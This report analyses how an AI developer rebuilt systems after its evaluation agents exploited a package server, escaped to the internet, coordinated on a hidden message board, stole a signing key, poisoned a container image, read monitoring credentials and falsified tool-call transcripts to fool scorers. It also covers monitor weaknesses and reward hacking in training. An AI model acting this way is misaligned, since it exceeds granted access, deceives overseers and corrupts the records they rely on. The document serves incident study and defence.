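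The guide includes a fictional data breach in which several groups share the decision to return servers to service. Incident responders and outside experts help the recovery team confirm that the rebuilt servers no longer have the original weakness. The servers must meet the security team's requirements before they return, and the business owners test that everything works. Recovery ends when staff determine that the data is sound, the weakness is fixed and the intruder has gone. Involving outsiders is sensible because the people who did the rebuild can easily miss their own mistakes and may be under pressure to finish.

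NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (SP 800-61 revision 3, 2025) has a shorter list. Staff should check backups before using them, and before production use they should check the restored systems for traces of the intruder and fix the root cause. Searching for known traces has the same weakness here as in a repair. NIST adds that when a highly sophisticated intruder's methods are not fully known, it may be necessary to replace the hardware of every compromised system. It leaves organisations to write their own criteria for declaring the recovery over.

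Some regulators ask for more certainty than any check can provide. The Central Bank of Bahrain (2021), for example, tells the firms it licenses to validate that recovered systems are "free of compromise" before returning them to normal use. These firms still have to decide what probability of remaining compromise they will accept.

Chiu proposes making that decision for one part of an organisation at a time. A factory chooses a limited job, such as making one family of products for 48 hours, and lists everything the job depends on. It restarts the job only if every item is available, sufficiently trusted, supported by enough evidence and approved as safe. The factory also decides in advance what would make it stop again. Chiu doesn't set numerical thresholds or test the method in a real factory.

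For each restart, Chiu wants a file of evidence that someone outside the recovery team can review. The file records where the restored data came from, what the search for the intruder found, the state of the credentials, the test results, the monitoring plan and the remaining risk. Leaders can then question specific assumptions instead of relying on the team's general confidence.

Leaders can then compare the cost of more evidence with the loss it might prevent. Suppose a second breach through an identity server would cost $10 million, and one check has lowered the chance of infection to 2.2%. A second independent check that catches 80% of cases is worth up to about $174,000, and a third about $35,000. For a server where a breach would cost only $100,000, the second check is worth about $1,700. Leaders could therefore reasonably return an ordinary server to service after one good check and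 keep the identity server offline for two more.

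## How OpenAI's first rebuild failed in July 2026

On 7 July 2026, OpenAI let its cybersecurity evaluations resume after rebuilding a server that AI agents had taken over. Within hours, agents were using the new server to reach the internet, access they were not supposed to have. OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the incident gives the times of many events to the minute, so readers can check what the rebuild achieved. Unlike a human intruder, these agents could operate only while OpenAI ran them.

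### Why the agents shared a package server

OpenAI runs each agent in its own container, often without direct internet access, but many tasks require an agent to install software packages. OpenAI therefore ran its own copy of Artifactory, a package server made by JFrog that downloads packages from public sources and caches them. This let agents install packages without contacting the public sources themselves, and it made installation more reliable.

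Many containers used the same Artifactory credential because they all needed the same service. Every agent could reach the Artifactory server, which was connected to the internet. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) explain in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that Artifactory does not keep its users' activity separate, so agents could notice one another there. The three investigators, from the AI safety research organisations METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI.

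Artifactory was a trusted server connected to many hosts, much like OpenAI's monitoring stack, though not part of it.

### From the first takeover to the rebuild

Agents began leaving messages for one another on Artifactory on 12 May and first reached the internet through it on 26 May. An internal team saw signs of both in late May, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), but the leaders who handled the later incident did not know about the messages or understand their importance.

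On 26 June, agents working on the ExploitGym benchmark gained administrator access to Artifactory and created two administrator accounts. By 29 June they could run their own commands on the server.

OpenAI's security monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, after agents scanned the research network. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym and found that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other systems. On-call staff still advised that the run did not need to stop. OpenAI doesn't explain why they gave this advice, but it was possibly because some hostile-looking activity was normal during an ExploitGym run.

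The run continued for another week, until Artifactory crashed late on 4 July under the agents' heavy use. While restoring the service the next day, responders found an unauthorised account, programs that had been added and settings that had been changed. They opened a security incident at 19:50 UTC and that day took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials.

A rebuilt server came online at 01:16 on 6 July, less than five and a half hours after the incident opened. Staff removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the agents' known route to administrator access and limited the requests agents could make. Wijk and colleagues describe the server as freshly initialised, and OpenAI attested to them that the change wiped the cache and its messages.

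On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new server failed. OpenAI approved restarting the experiments on 7 July, and agents reached a public website at 00:06 on 8 July.

That was about 47 hours after the rebuild, but the cybersecurity evaluations had been paused for much of that time. The earliest runs in the investigators' data began at around 21:00 on 7 July, so the new protections may have lasted only about three hours after the evaluations resumed.

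### What the rebuild fixed and what it left

The rebuild removed the persistence on the old server. OpenAI reports no sign that the agents' accounts or programs survived, and the known route to administrator access stayed closed. Agents tried and failed to regain that access on 9 July, but succeeded on 13 July, a week after the rebuild, through a different flaw.

The new server ran the same product, which still had unfixed flaws. OpenAI told JFrog about the first one on 6 July. The Hacker News' *JFrog Confirms OpenAI Models Exploited Artifactory Zero-Day Before Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that several public records of Artifactory flaws appeared on 27 July, three weeks later. Willison (2026), a software developer, pointed out that JFrog's release notes credited OpenAI staff with finding eight flaws. Agents may not have used all eight, but blocking one route clearly did not make the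 server safe.

The agents also still had a shared place to write after losing the shared credential, and they had a new message board by the afternoon of 8 July. According to OpenAI, the rebuild had cleared the old board only as a side effect. The technical report also mentions messages on a second Artifactory server in June but does not say whether staff rebuilt that server.

Finally, OpenAI restarted agents with the same aims as before. Its models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of those 198 may be impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board in July. An agent stuck on one had a strong incentive to look for the answer elsewhere. The model behind most of the activity had also been trained while the earlier message board and internet access existed, and work on the server could not change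 what it had learned.

Even if OpenAI staff had reinstalled every host in the research network on 6 July, agents could still have escaped through a flaw in the new copy of Artifactory. There is therefore little evidence that the rebuild failed simply because OpenAI rebuilt too little.

Repair would also have failed, because the people in charge did not know what another team had seen in May. They understood less than Bartock and colleagues want investigators to understand before recovery starts.

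Attestation would not have stopped the restart either. The server was running genuine software, so its measurements would have matched the reference values.

It would have been more useful for OpenAI to cut the rebuilt server's real internet connection, run a few of the same agents against it, and see whether they could reach a decoy address outside. ExploitGym turned out to be a very good test of the server, but OpenAI ran it while the server was connected to the real internet.

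### The stolen signing key

On 13 July, agents ran their own code on Artifactory and stole the key it used to sign login tokens. Anyone with the key could pose as an administrator, as with the forged cloud logins in the Orion campaign. Half an hour later, the agents were using a forged token to list the server's users and permissions. By then, agents had also broken into Hugging Face, which began a separate rebuild.

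The agents left key material in a part of the Artifactory cache that anyone on the system could read without logging in. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found it during a separate evaluation and regained administrator access. They could make new credentials whenever they wanted, so they did not need a hidden program on the server.

The files in the cache were therefore a form of persistence, even if nobody had left them there for that purpose. Neither deleting every unauthorised account on 14 July nor a rebuild that restored the old signing key would have closed this route.

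That day, agents used a publicly known Linux flaw to take control of the machine their container ran on. They also gained administrator rights over a cluster, a group of machines that OpenAI managed together. They read 956 secrets from the service where OpenAI stored passwords and keys, including sensor credentials for the security monitoring tool.

| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 July, 12:03 | The monitoring tool raises an alert about unusual identity-related activity |
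| 14:43 | Agents read the 956 secrets |
| 15:59 | Agents gain full control of a machine in the cluster |
| 16:48 | An agent creates another Artifactory administrator account |
| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July, 00:55 | Responders delete the new administrator account |

The agents read the secrets two hours and 40 minutes after the alert, but responders did not begin to stop the runs until more than five and a half hours after the alert. Automatically pausing the evaluation when the alert came might have prevented the agents from reading the secrets.

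### What the sensor credentials could have allowed

A sensor is the program that a monitoring tool runs on each host. The access its credentials give depends on the product. If they only let a sensor report to the central server, an intruder might be able to send false reports. If they also give access to the tool's central controls, an intruder could read its alerts, exclude hosts from monitoring or perhaps send commands to every host with a sensor. In that last case, the monitoring tool would be in the same position as Orion, and every host it monitored would be suspect.

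OpenAI reports that the agents read the credentials, but it doesn't say what rights the credentials carried, whether any agent tried to use them, or whether staff rebuilt the monitoring tool. Staff began revoking affected credentials on 19 July, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), a timeline of OpenAI's August conference talk. The sensor credentials should have been among those revoked, but the timeline doesn't list them.

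Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the agents disabled the monitoring tool. The alert at 12:03 shows that at least part of the tool was working before the agents read its credentials. But a lack of alerts after 14:43 is weaker evidence that nothing else happened. To rule out tampering, OpenAI would need records that the agents could not alter with those credentials, such as the cloud provider's logs of who used the tool's accounts. OpenAI has not said whether it checked any such records.

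Other records have the same problem. OpenAI copied the message board for Wijk and colleagues on 20 July, after agents had taken control of a cluster running Artifactory. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had materially altered the messages, but could not rule it out. The attack on OpenAI's own systems was outside their remit, and they had no transcripts from it.

Hugging Face's logs provided evidence about earlier events, including the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and an outside account that the agents had used to store files. Two of the credentials that OpenAI found in the agents' files were ones Hugging Face had already replaced. To hide that connection, the agents would have had to alter both companies' records. But Hugging Face's logs can't show what happened inside OpenAI on 19 July.

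### The poisoned container image

Starting on 9 July, agents also tampered with the contents of the Artifactory cache. They stored their own container image under the name of a trusted image from CyberGym, a benchmark related to ExploitGym. New containers start from a stored image, so a system that requested the trusted image could have received the agents' version.

The agents' task was to break into a system. They were trying to get it to start from their image, which would have let them control it and complete the task. OpenAI confirmed that the agents had replaced the image in the cache, but found no evidence that any workload had downloaded or run the replacement.

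Wijk and colleagues provide some independent support for this conclusion. They found that agents had placed modified targets in the cache but had not found a way to make a running target reload from it. The agents discussed their progress at length on the message board, so a success would probably have left a trace there.

That evidence is weaker for containers that OpenAI itself started later. More groups of agents joined on 10 and 11 July, and a new target that requested the CyberGym image could have received the wrong one without an agent doing anything further. Download records could show whether any did, but OpenAI doesn't say which ones it used. Artifactory's own records would be doubtful from 13 July, when agents became administrators again. Records from the machines that started the containers would be better evidence, at least until agents took over one of those machines on 19 July.

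The agents replaced the image three days after the first rebuild, so that rebuild didn't install the poisoned version. A later rebuild from the same cache might have. If OpenAI's systems had requested the image by its hash, as Aqua now recommends for Trivy's GitHub component, they would have rejected the agents' version.

### The second response

OpenAI's second response was much broader. In the first hours of 20 July, responders shut down six groups of containers that agents had created, disabled 311 Artifactory repositories used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts. They reimaged the worker machines they knew agents had compromised. They also began fully rebuilding the compromised cluster, the cloud service that managed it, the database and the storage.

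The company therefore both repaired and rebuilt its systems. Removing the known accounts was quick, and rebuilding the cluster and storage could remove things nobody had found. Rebuilding the storage was especially important because agents had found the stolen key material in the cache.

OpenAI also changed the design this time. It blocked ExploitGym, initially denied all outbound network access to workloads in the affected research environment, and required each workload to run in a small virtual machine. It then removed Artifactory from that environment, rather than just closing a route through it as staff had on 6 July, so agents there had no Artifactory server to attack.

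OpenAI could stop the intruders by finding and ending all their runs. By 23 July staff had reported shutting down every workload that used the family of research models involved, and had locked the models' weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned). On 29 July they found and shut down one more version that was still in use. OPSSHIELD similarly missed a scheduled task in its first check of cPGuard servers.

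OpenAI has not given a completion date for the rebuild, the number of machines it covered or the evidence that the new systems are clean. It also hasn't said whether staff replaced all 956 secrets, which they should have done because the agents had read every one.

### Whether the new controls are independent

In the security part of its plan of action, OpenAI assumes that agents will sometimes break through a control. High-risk code will run in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network restrictions, one around the sandbox and one around the cluster. Compromised services should be unable to change their own network limits. OpenAI also plans to add more sensors on hosts, decoys that reveal intruders, and regular tests in which its own models look for weaknesses.

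Two layers are much better than one if agents work alone. Suppose 10,000 agents each have a 0.1% chance of getting through a single layer, independently of one another. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.999^10,000 ≈ 99.995%

If each agent has to get through a second, equally strong layer by itself, its chance of escaping falls to one in a million, and the chance that any of the 10,000 escapes falls to about 1%. But if the first agent through the first layer can tell the others how to follow, all 10,000 can attack the second layer, and the chance that at least one escapes returns to about 99.99%.

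Copies of the same model often try the same things, so the real chances would be less extreme. The example still shows why a message board can undo much of the benefit of a second layer. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in July, and that about 1,200 of them used the main message board. Preventing agents from communicating with each other is therefore part of keeping them off the internet.

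The layers also need separate administrators and separately stored credentials. OpenAI's plan calls for independent controls but doesn't specify where their credentials will be stored. Keeping the monitoring tool's credentials outside the clusters it monitors would address the weakness that agents exposed on 19 July.

The early results are mixed, with much faster detection but another failure of isolation. In September 2026 a model in training reached the internet again, this time through a network misconfiguration, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI's monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. In July, eleven and a half days had passed between the agents' return to the internet and the alert that led OpenAI to discover what they were doing.

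RBC-Ukraine's *ИИ может взломать систему изнутри* reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after the September incident. In November the company acknowledged that isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

### Outside validation and approval to restart

In a July update, OpenAI (2026) said it had brought in the security company CrowdStrike to validate its understanding of what the models had done in the OpenAI and Hugging Face networks, and of the effect on others. CrowdStrike also helped identify improvements. OpenAI has not said that CrowdStrike tested whether the rebuilt systems were clean, which is a separate task from confirming an account of the attack.

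CrowdStrike also has a commercial interest in its relationship with OpenAI. CrowdStrike (2026) announced an expanded partnership under which it sells protection for OpenAI's coding agents and uses an OpenAI model in its own services. Its findings may still be correct, but this interest gives readers who can't see them less reason to rely on them.

Wijk and colleagues were more independent in this respect. They took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models for their experiments, and they published their own report. But their scope excluded the repairs, OpenAI's own investigation and the attack on its infrastructure. RBC-Ukraine reports that METR and Redwood later spent three weeks testing OpenAI's safety systems and found several weaknesses. They were testing the new safeguards, so their results don't establish whether anything survived the July rebuild.

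OpenAI also promises clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts from the systems that monitor agents' reasoning, it now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A similar rule for network alerts would have stopped the run on 27 June, because responders had confirmed that the activity was real.

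In its published rules for restarting, OpenAI says it will approve each type of workload separately, subject to monitoring, review and limits on its network access, but it doesn't specify what evidence the approver must see. The approver should at least have the results of a serious attempt to escape from the rebuilt environment by people or agents who did not build it. The three failed requests are the only escape attempts OpenAI has reported from the period between the rebuild and the restart on 7 July.

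## Whether an AI developer's transcripts, monitors and scores can still be used

After rebuilding its servers, an AI developer still has the records it collected while agents controlled the old servers. It uses such records to decide whether a model is safe to release, so it has to work out which ones are still reliable.

The transcript is the most detailed record, storing an agent's reasoning, commands and results during a run. Scores come from an evaluation harness, the software that gives a model its test tasks, runs its actions and collects the results. The harness's scorer decides whether the model passed. Developers also use AI monitors, programs that read an agent's reasoning or actions and flag misconduct, many of them models themselves. A false entry in a transcript can mislead a scorer or monitor that reads it.

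A human intruder edits logs to avoid getting caught, but an AI agent under test may have a more immediate motive, because the logs can determine whether it passes.

### Why the agents wanted to change their transcripts

In ExploitGym, an agent retrieves a secret string, called a flag, to prove that it has broken into its target. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents found a way to calculate the flag for any task without breaking into anything, according to Wijk and colleagues. But the agents had read the benchmark's paper and believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts to check that they had used the intended flaw. They called an agent "poisoned" if it had already seen its calculated flag, because they expected the scorer to find the flag too early in the transcript and disqualify the agent.

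The agents spent days trying to deceive their way past a check that OpenAI was not running. Without that check, the scorer would have accepted a calculated flag.

At least 20% of the agents in the investigators' data showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates, which used looser criteria and included other kinds of tampering with the scorer, were around 50%. Whenever the investigators saw an agent explain why it wanted to change its transcript, it meant to fool the scorer, not people. This is only slightly reassuring, since a false result can mislead people too. The agents also often reasoned about getting past automated security checks at OpenAI and Hugging Face.

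A search of all the transcripts found no attempt by the agents to disguise their reasoning. That makes the reasoning the most useful part of these transcripts, because an agent that planned to fake a result usually wrote down the plan. Wijk and colleagues aren't sure why the agents assumed that nobody would score their reasoning. A model that expected its reasoning to be scored might be more careful about what it wrote.

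### What the investigators found

Wijk and colleagues visited OpenAI three times between 29 July and 16 August. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained falsified tool calls. A tool call is a command that an agent sends to a program, and in a falsified one the transcript shows a command or result that differs from what happened. In one test, the transcript showed a command that should have returned "REAL" with the result "SPOOFTEST", and the command shown never ran.

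All the falsified calls the investigators found were small, obvious tests, and they found no run in which an agent had used the method to fake a pass. To use the method, an agent first had to take steps that appear in its transcript, so a careful reader can tell when its results became doubtful. Many agents also aimed to delete or rewrite earlier entries, but the investigators saw no sign that any had succeeded by 13 July. They could not check the following week, when agents took over much more of OpenAI's infrastructure.

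The investigators did not learn of the successfully falsified tool calls until their third visit. Before then, they had worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, and these turned out to cover only about 30% of the relevant activity. For the third visit, OpenAI added every transcript that matched a simple search for use of the main message board. To test whether the new set was complete, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for their authors. They traced 93 to the exact action that had sent them and most of the rest to a likely author.

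### OpenAI's statement about its logs

OpenAI's technical report, published the same day, 26 August, acknowledges that models tried to erase or tamper with their outputs and message logs. But it states that none of the attempts OpenAI observed to manipulate records of tool use affected "the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". Wijk and colleagues, who received their transcripts from OpenAI, write that agents altered outputs "in our actual transcripts".

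If OpenAI's monitors read those same transcripts, the two statements conflict. There are several ways in which both could be true:

- **The scorer read no transcripts.** False results in an ExploitGym transcript could not have affected a scorer that checked only the flag. This would explain OpenAI's statement about graders, but not the part about monitors.
- **The monitors read a different log.** OpenAI may have a separate record that the agents could not reach. It has at least some other source, because it gave the investigators exact times for 20 tool calls, and the transcripts did not include times for individual actions.
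- **OpenAI meant that nobody edited the log.** If an agent makes a tool return a false result, the log can store that result exactly as it arrived. The log is then intact but wrong, like the invented log text at Hugging Face.

In the last case, OpenAI's statement would be accurate but not very useful, since a monitor would still have read false results. OpenAI doesn't say in that passage which logs it means. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their remit.

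OpenAI could use the 96 transcripts to settle whether the falsification reached the monitor's log. For each falsified call, it could compare the log entry that a monitor would have read with a record of the commands that really ran. That record would have to come from outside the agent's virtual machine, because agents had full control of some of those machines from 9 July. If the log entry contains the real command and result, it is an independent record that OpenAI can use to correct the transcripts.

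Until OpenAI publishes such a comparison, the investigators' account is better supported. The investigators describe specific falsified calls in transcripts they read, while OpenAI makes a general statement about the attempts it observed.

### The limits of the inquiry

OpenAI chose the dates the inquiry covered and agreed on its seven questions with the investigators. The questions did not include whether OpenAI's safeguards worked. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, although the investigators say the report discloses any removal that was important to their conclusions. They admit that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their drafting decisions, but they stand by their findings.

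The figure of 96 is a minimum, because the search missed some cases, including one by the agent that had started the main message board. Small, clumsy tests are also the easiest falsifications to notice, and a skilled agent might leave no trace in the transcript. Wijk and colleagues reply that if agents had become that skilled, some transcripts should show attempts of intermediate quality, and they found none. This argument is good when applied to agents that shared their progress on the board, but weaker for an agent that worked alone.

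Another problem is that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, did most of the transcript reading. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), so people could not have read them all in six days. The investigators used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Copies of Sol searched the transcripts, labelled suspicious entries and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis.

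Some of that analysis was wrong. One copy of Sol overlooked a large part of the data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second copy to review the case, it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying. The investigators noticed no outright lies from Sol but weren't confident they would have caught one.

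The agents' conduct is another reason not to rely on one model to report on its copies. Across all the transcripts, the investigators found three to six agents that considered telling a person about the misconduct, and none did.

People could check Sol's work by sampling. Suppose they take 100 random transcripts in which Sol found no falsification, compare every tool call with an independent record, and find no falsification either. If 3% or more of such transcripts contained falsified calls, the chance of this result would be below 5% (0.97^100 ≈ 0.048). Sol found no falsification in about 1,200 transcripts, so it would probably have missed falsified calls in no more than 36 of them. A model from another developer could repeat the search, though it might make some of the same mistakes.

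### What a 7% rate could do to a score

Suppose a developer runs 1,000 tests and records 300 passes, a pass rate of 30%. It then discovers that agents falsified 70 of the runs. Both the true pass rate and the effect of discarding those 70 runs depend on what happened in them.

| What the 70 falsified runs were | Recorded pass rate | True pass rate | Pass rate after discarding the 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
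| Failures that agents disguised as passes | 30% | 23% | 24.7% |
| A typical mix of 21 passes and 49 failures, all recorded correctly | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Failures on impossible tasks, all recorded correctly | 30% | 30% | 32.3% |

In the first case the recorded score is seven points too high. Random variation would not explain this gap, because the standard error for 1,000 runs at this pass rate is about 1.4 points. The same 70 runs would distort the result more on a harder test, where the recorded pass rate could be 10% when the true rate is 3%. They could also reverse the ranking of two models, or push a model's score over a limit the developer had set for dangerous abilities.

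The last case is closest to what happened at OpenAI, where the agents on the message board mostly had tasks that no model had ever solved. Deleting their runs would remove failures and make the model look more capable than it is. A developer can therefore safely discard falsified runs only if they resemble the other runs, and usually has to rerun the tasks to find out.

The 7% figure covers only agents that had used the message board, out of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched that month. If there were 20,000 runs and only those 96 contained falsified calls, the rate would be about 0.5%, and the score could be wrong by half a point at most. The rate was probably lower among agents that had not used the board, since most of those that falsified results learned the method there, but the investigators did not search the other transcripts.

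A bigger problem for ExploitGym's scores than falsified tool calls was that any agent that knew how to calculate its flag could have submitted it and passed. Many held back only because they wrongly believed the scorer would catch them. Wijk and colleagues did not look closely at the agents' final submissions, and many runs stopped abruptly on 12 July, probably before the agents could submit anything. The scores are also a poor measure of what one agent can do alone, because hundreds of agents were sharing their work.

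### Which evaluations to rerun

A developer should first check every evaluation whose agents could reach the compromised system, even if the transcripts look normal. At OpenAI, agents first wrote a file of their own to the shared package server on 20 April 2026, and OpenAI cut off the research environment's access to the server only after the July intrusion. Three months of evaluations may therefore need checking. Rerunning all of them would be expensive, so the developer could rerun only those that affected a decision about releasing or restricting a model, and mark the rest as unreliable.

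The new runs need a repaired environment in which agents can't communicate with one another. They also need new flags that agents can't calculate, since the method for calculating the old ones may still be in leftover files or messages.

Impossible tasks led to much of the misconduct in July, so a developer that wants to measure ability should remove the ones it can identify. A few would still be useful in a separate, well-isolated test of honesty, because an agent that passes an impossible task must have cheated.

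### Rescoring from records the agent could not reach

A developer can rescore an old run without repeating it if there are records that cover the step being scored and that neither the agent nor the evaluation harness can change. For a hacking task, the target machine might have recorded how the agent got in, and the network might have recorded which machines it contacted. A network log could show that an agent contacted Hugging Face but not whether it used the intended flaw in its target.

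Rescoring the old transcripts with a better scorer would not be enough, because they would still contain the same false results. A more thorough scorer might just produce more detailed wrong conclusions from them.

If the scorer is a model, it also needs testing. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports that in November 2026 the AI developer Anthropic recommended comparing AI graders with human experts and recording the exact configuration of each test so that others can reproduce the result. This record is especially valuable after a compromise, because without it a developer can't tell whether a new score differs because the old one was false or because the test has changed.

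### Retesting the monitors

OpenAI has tried its monitors on the July runs and reports that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. In preliminary experiments, a separate model that reviews risky commands before they run would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested.

These results are encouraging, but OpenAI revised and expanded its monitoring after studying this incident, so the July runs are a poor test of how well the monitors would work on unfamiliar misconduct. The agents had also written their plans down openly, which made the misconduct easier to detect.

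Planted cases would be a better test. People who did not build the monitor should insert misconduct that only they know about into ordinary transcripts. They should make two versions of each case, one with the real tool results and one with false results that hide the misconduct. Suppose the monitor catches 180 of 200 cases in the first version and 120 in the second. False results raised its miss rate from 10% to 40%, so it depends heavily on records that an agent may be able to change. Another set of cases should keep the real results but remove the incriminating reasoning, to test how well the monitor catches an agent that reveals less in its reasoning.

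The testers also need to count false alarms. If 1% of 10,000 runs contain misconduct, a monitor that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will raise 90 correct alerts and 99 false ones. Staff who get that many false alarms may start to dismiss the real ones.

Outsiders have found weaknesses in such monitors at two companies. METR reported in March 2026 that one of its employees had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. A similar test at OpenAI, published in October, also found vulnerabilities. That month, METR argued that companies should treat their tools for observing AI agents as security-critical infrastructure, because AI systems have begun to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

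### When several developers use the same evaluator

Developers often hire other companies to build and run their tests, so one supplier's mistake can affect several developers. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own evaluation runs for similar behaviour. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the three incidents it found, across six runs, in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations.

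All three incidents involved test environments from Irregular, a security company. Anthropic's instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the models did have access. The earliest incident was in April, and neither company noticed until late July. The two victims that Anthropic could reach had not noticed either.

Anthropic's transcripts were still good evidence. The company began the search on 23 July and had identified all three incidents by the next day. The models mostly believed the real systems were part of the exercise, so they had little reason to hide their actions. Six runs in 141,006 would hardly change an average score, but the open connection could have affected more runs than that. A model might have used it just to look up an answer, which would harm nobody but make its score misleading.

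Meta had a similar incident, according to Risky Bulletin's *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky* (2026). An anonymous blog post, Onyx Digital Intelligence's *The evaluations were never sealed* (2026), counts seven disclosed incidents by early August and attributes five of them, across three leading AI developers, to Irregular's environments. One was a second incident at OpenAI, separate from the Hugging Face attack. The source is weak, but if its count is right, three competing companies depended on the same faulty arrangement, and agreement between their test results is less reassuring than it looked.

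The UK government's AI Security Institute found 19 instances of agents taking unsanctioned action on the live internet across 122 attempts at two of its tests in July (quoted in Willison, 2026). The institute knew of no resulting harm.

METR is a shared evaluator. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the risks from agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR holds confidential material from AI companies, which has made it a target for attackers. In March 2026 someone stole a METR key for using public AI models and ran up about $600,000 worth of usage over three weeks, as METR (2026) disclosed in August. METR did not notice at first because its own experiments regularly use enormous amounts of computing and produce many errors.

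In May, attackers who may have wanted access to the most advanced AI models searched METR's public systems for weaknesses. Around the same time, a bug in METR's public transcript viewer exposed unpublished evaluation data, including some sensitive model outputs that staff had stored there by mistake. An independent researcher found and reported the bug. METR believes the attackers never discovered it. The exposed connection was read-only, so they could not have used it to alter any records even if they had found it.

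METR shut down nearly all its public services when it learned of the May attack and later separated those services from its internal systems. It also had an outside security firm check its findings on the stolen key. Neither incident is a reason to doubt METR's published results. But a developer that sends its transcripts to an evaluator for safekeeping needs to know who can change them there, just as it does with its own storage.

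### What METR's reviews of Anthropic can establish

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers, among other things, how the company monitors its own use of its models. METR reviewed the part on misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or training were good enough.

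METR also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, partly because of examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. METR's access to material beyond that version therefore affected its assessment.

But METR based its review entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. METR could judge whether Anthropic's conclusions followed from its evidence, but not whether the underlying records were accurate. Anthropic also had the right to veto or redact the review, but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions in response to the company's comments.

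Some critics think METR can't do this job at all. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees. It is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, but the companies give it access and free use of their models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

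Gyges is right that METR has no authority to make a company hand over a log, and a company that dislikes a review can decline the next one. But METR has published unwelcome findings despite depending on the companies. Its joint report with Redwood described falsified tool calls on the day that OpenAI said its logs were unaffected, and its review of Anthropic criticised the company's monitoring.

Outside evaluators are being offered better access to AI developers' systems and data. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised them "ongoing, employee-like access", including to the company's training processes. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, Anthropic shared extensive internal data. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose that there were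 redactions and whether any finding depended on the redacted material. Under similar terms with OpenAI, METR could ask for the monitors' copies of the 96 falsified transcripts and, if OpenAI refused, tell the public that it had not been able to check them.

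## Whether a model shaped under compromised oversight can be cleared

When agents deceive a scorer during training, the false score changes the model, so the developer can't simply discard the score and run the process again, as they could after a test. The developer also can't restore the model the way a server's owner restores a server, by erasing the disk and installing clean software from elsewhere. A model's behaviour comes from its weights, which training adjusts little by little, and nobody has a clean copy of weights that a faulty training process produced.

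A matching hash or signature can't clear the model either, because it proves only that the weights file is unchanged. If training taught the model to cheat, the genuine file contains a model that cheats, much as Orion's genuine update contained the backdoor. No one can read weights the way a programmer reads source code, and Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, note that poisoned training data may leave no obvious traces in the finished system.

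### How a deceived scorer changes the weights

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and a scorer gives each attempt a reward. The training program then adjusts the weights to make the steps in well-rewarded attempts more likely. It has no information about how the model earned a reward, so it reinforces cheating that the scorer accepts in the same way as honest work.

A simplified version shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose the program keeps only the attempts that passed and trains the model to imitate them. The model cheats in a share p of its attempts. Cheating passes with probability a, and honest work passes with probability b. In the next round, the share of cheating is about

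pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

If the model starts by cheating 1% of the time, and cheating passes 90% of the time while honest work passes 10% of the time, the model will cheat 8% of the time after one round, 45% after two and 88% after three.

A better scorer slows this growth, but cheating keeps spreading as long as cheats pass more often than honest work. To stop the spread in this example, the scorer would have to reject eight out of nine cheats that now pass. On an impossible task, b is zero, so training can reinforce only accepted cheats, however rarely the scorer accepts one. Real training mixes many tasks and makes smaller adjustments, so cheating usually spreads more slowly.

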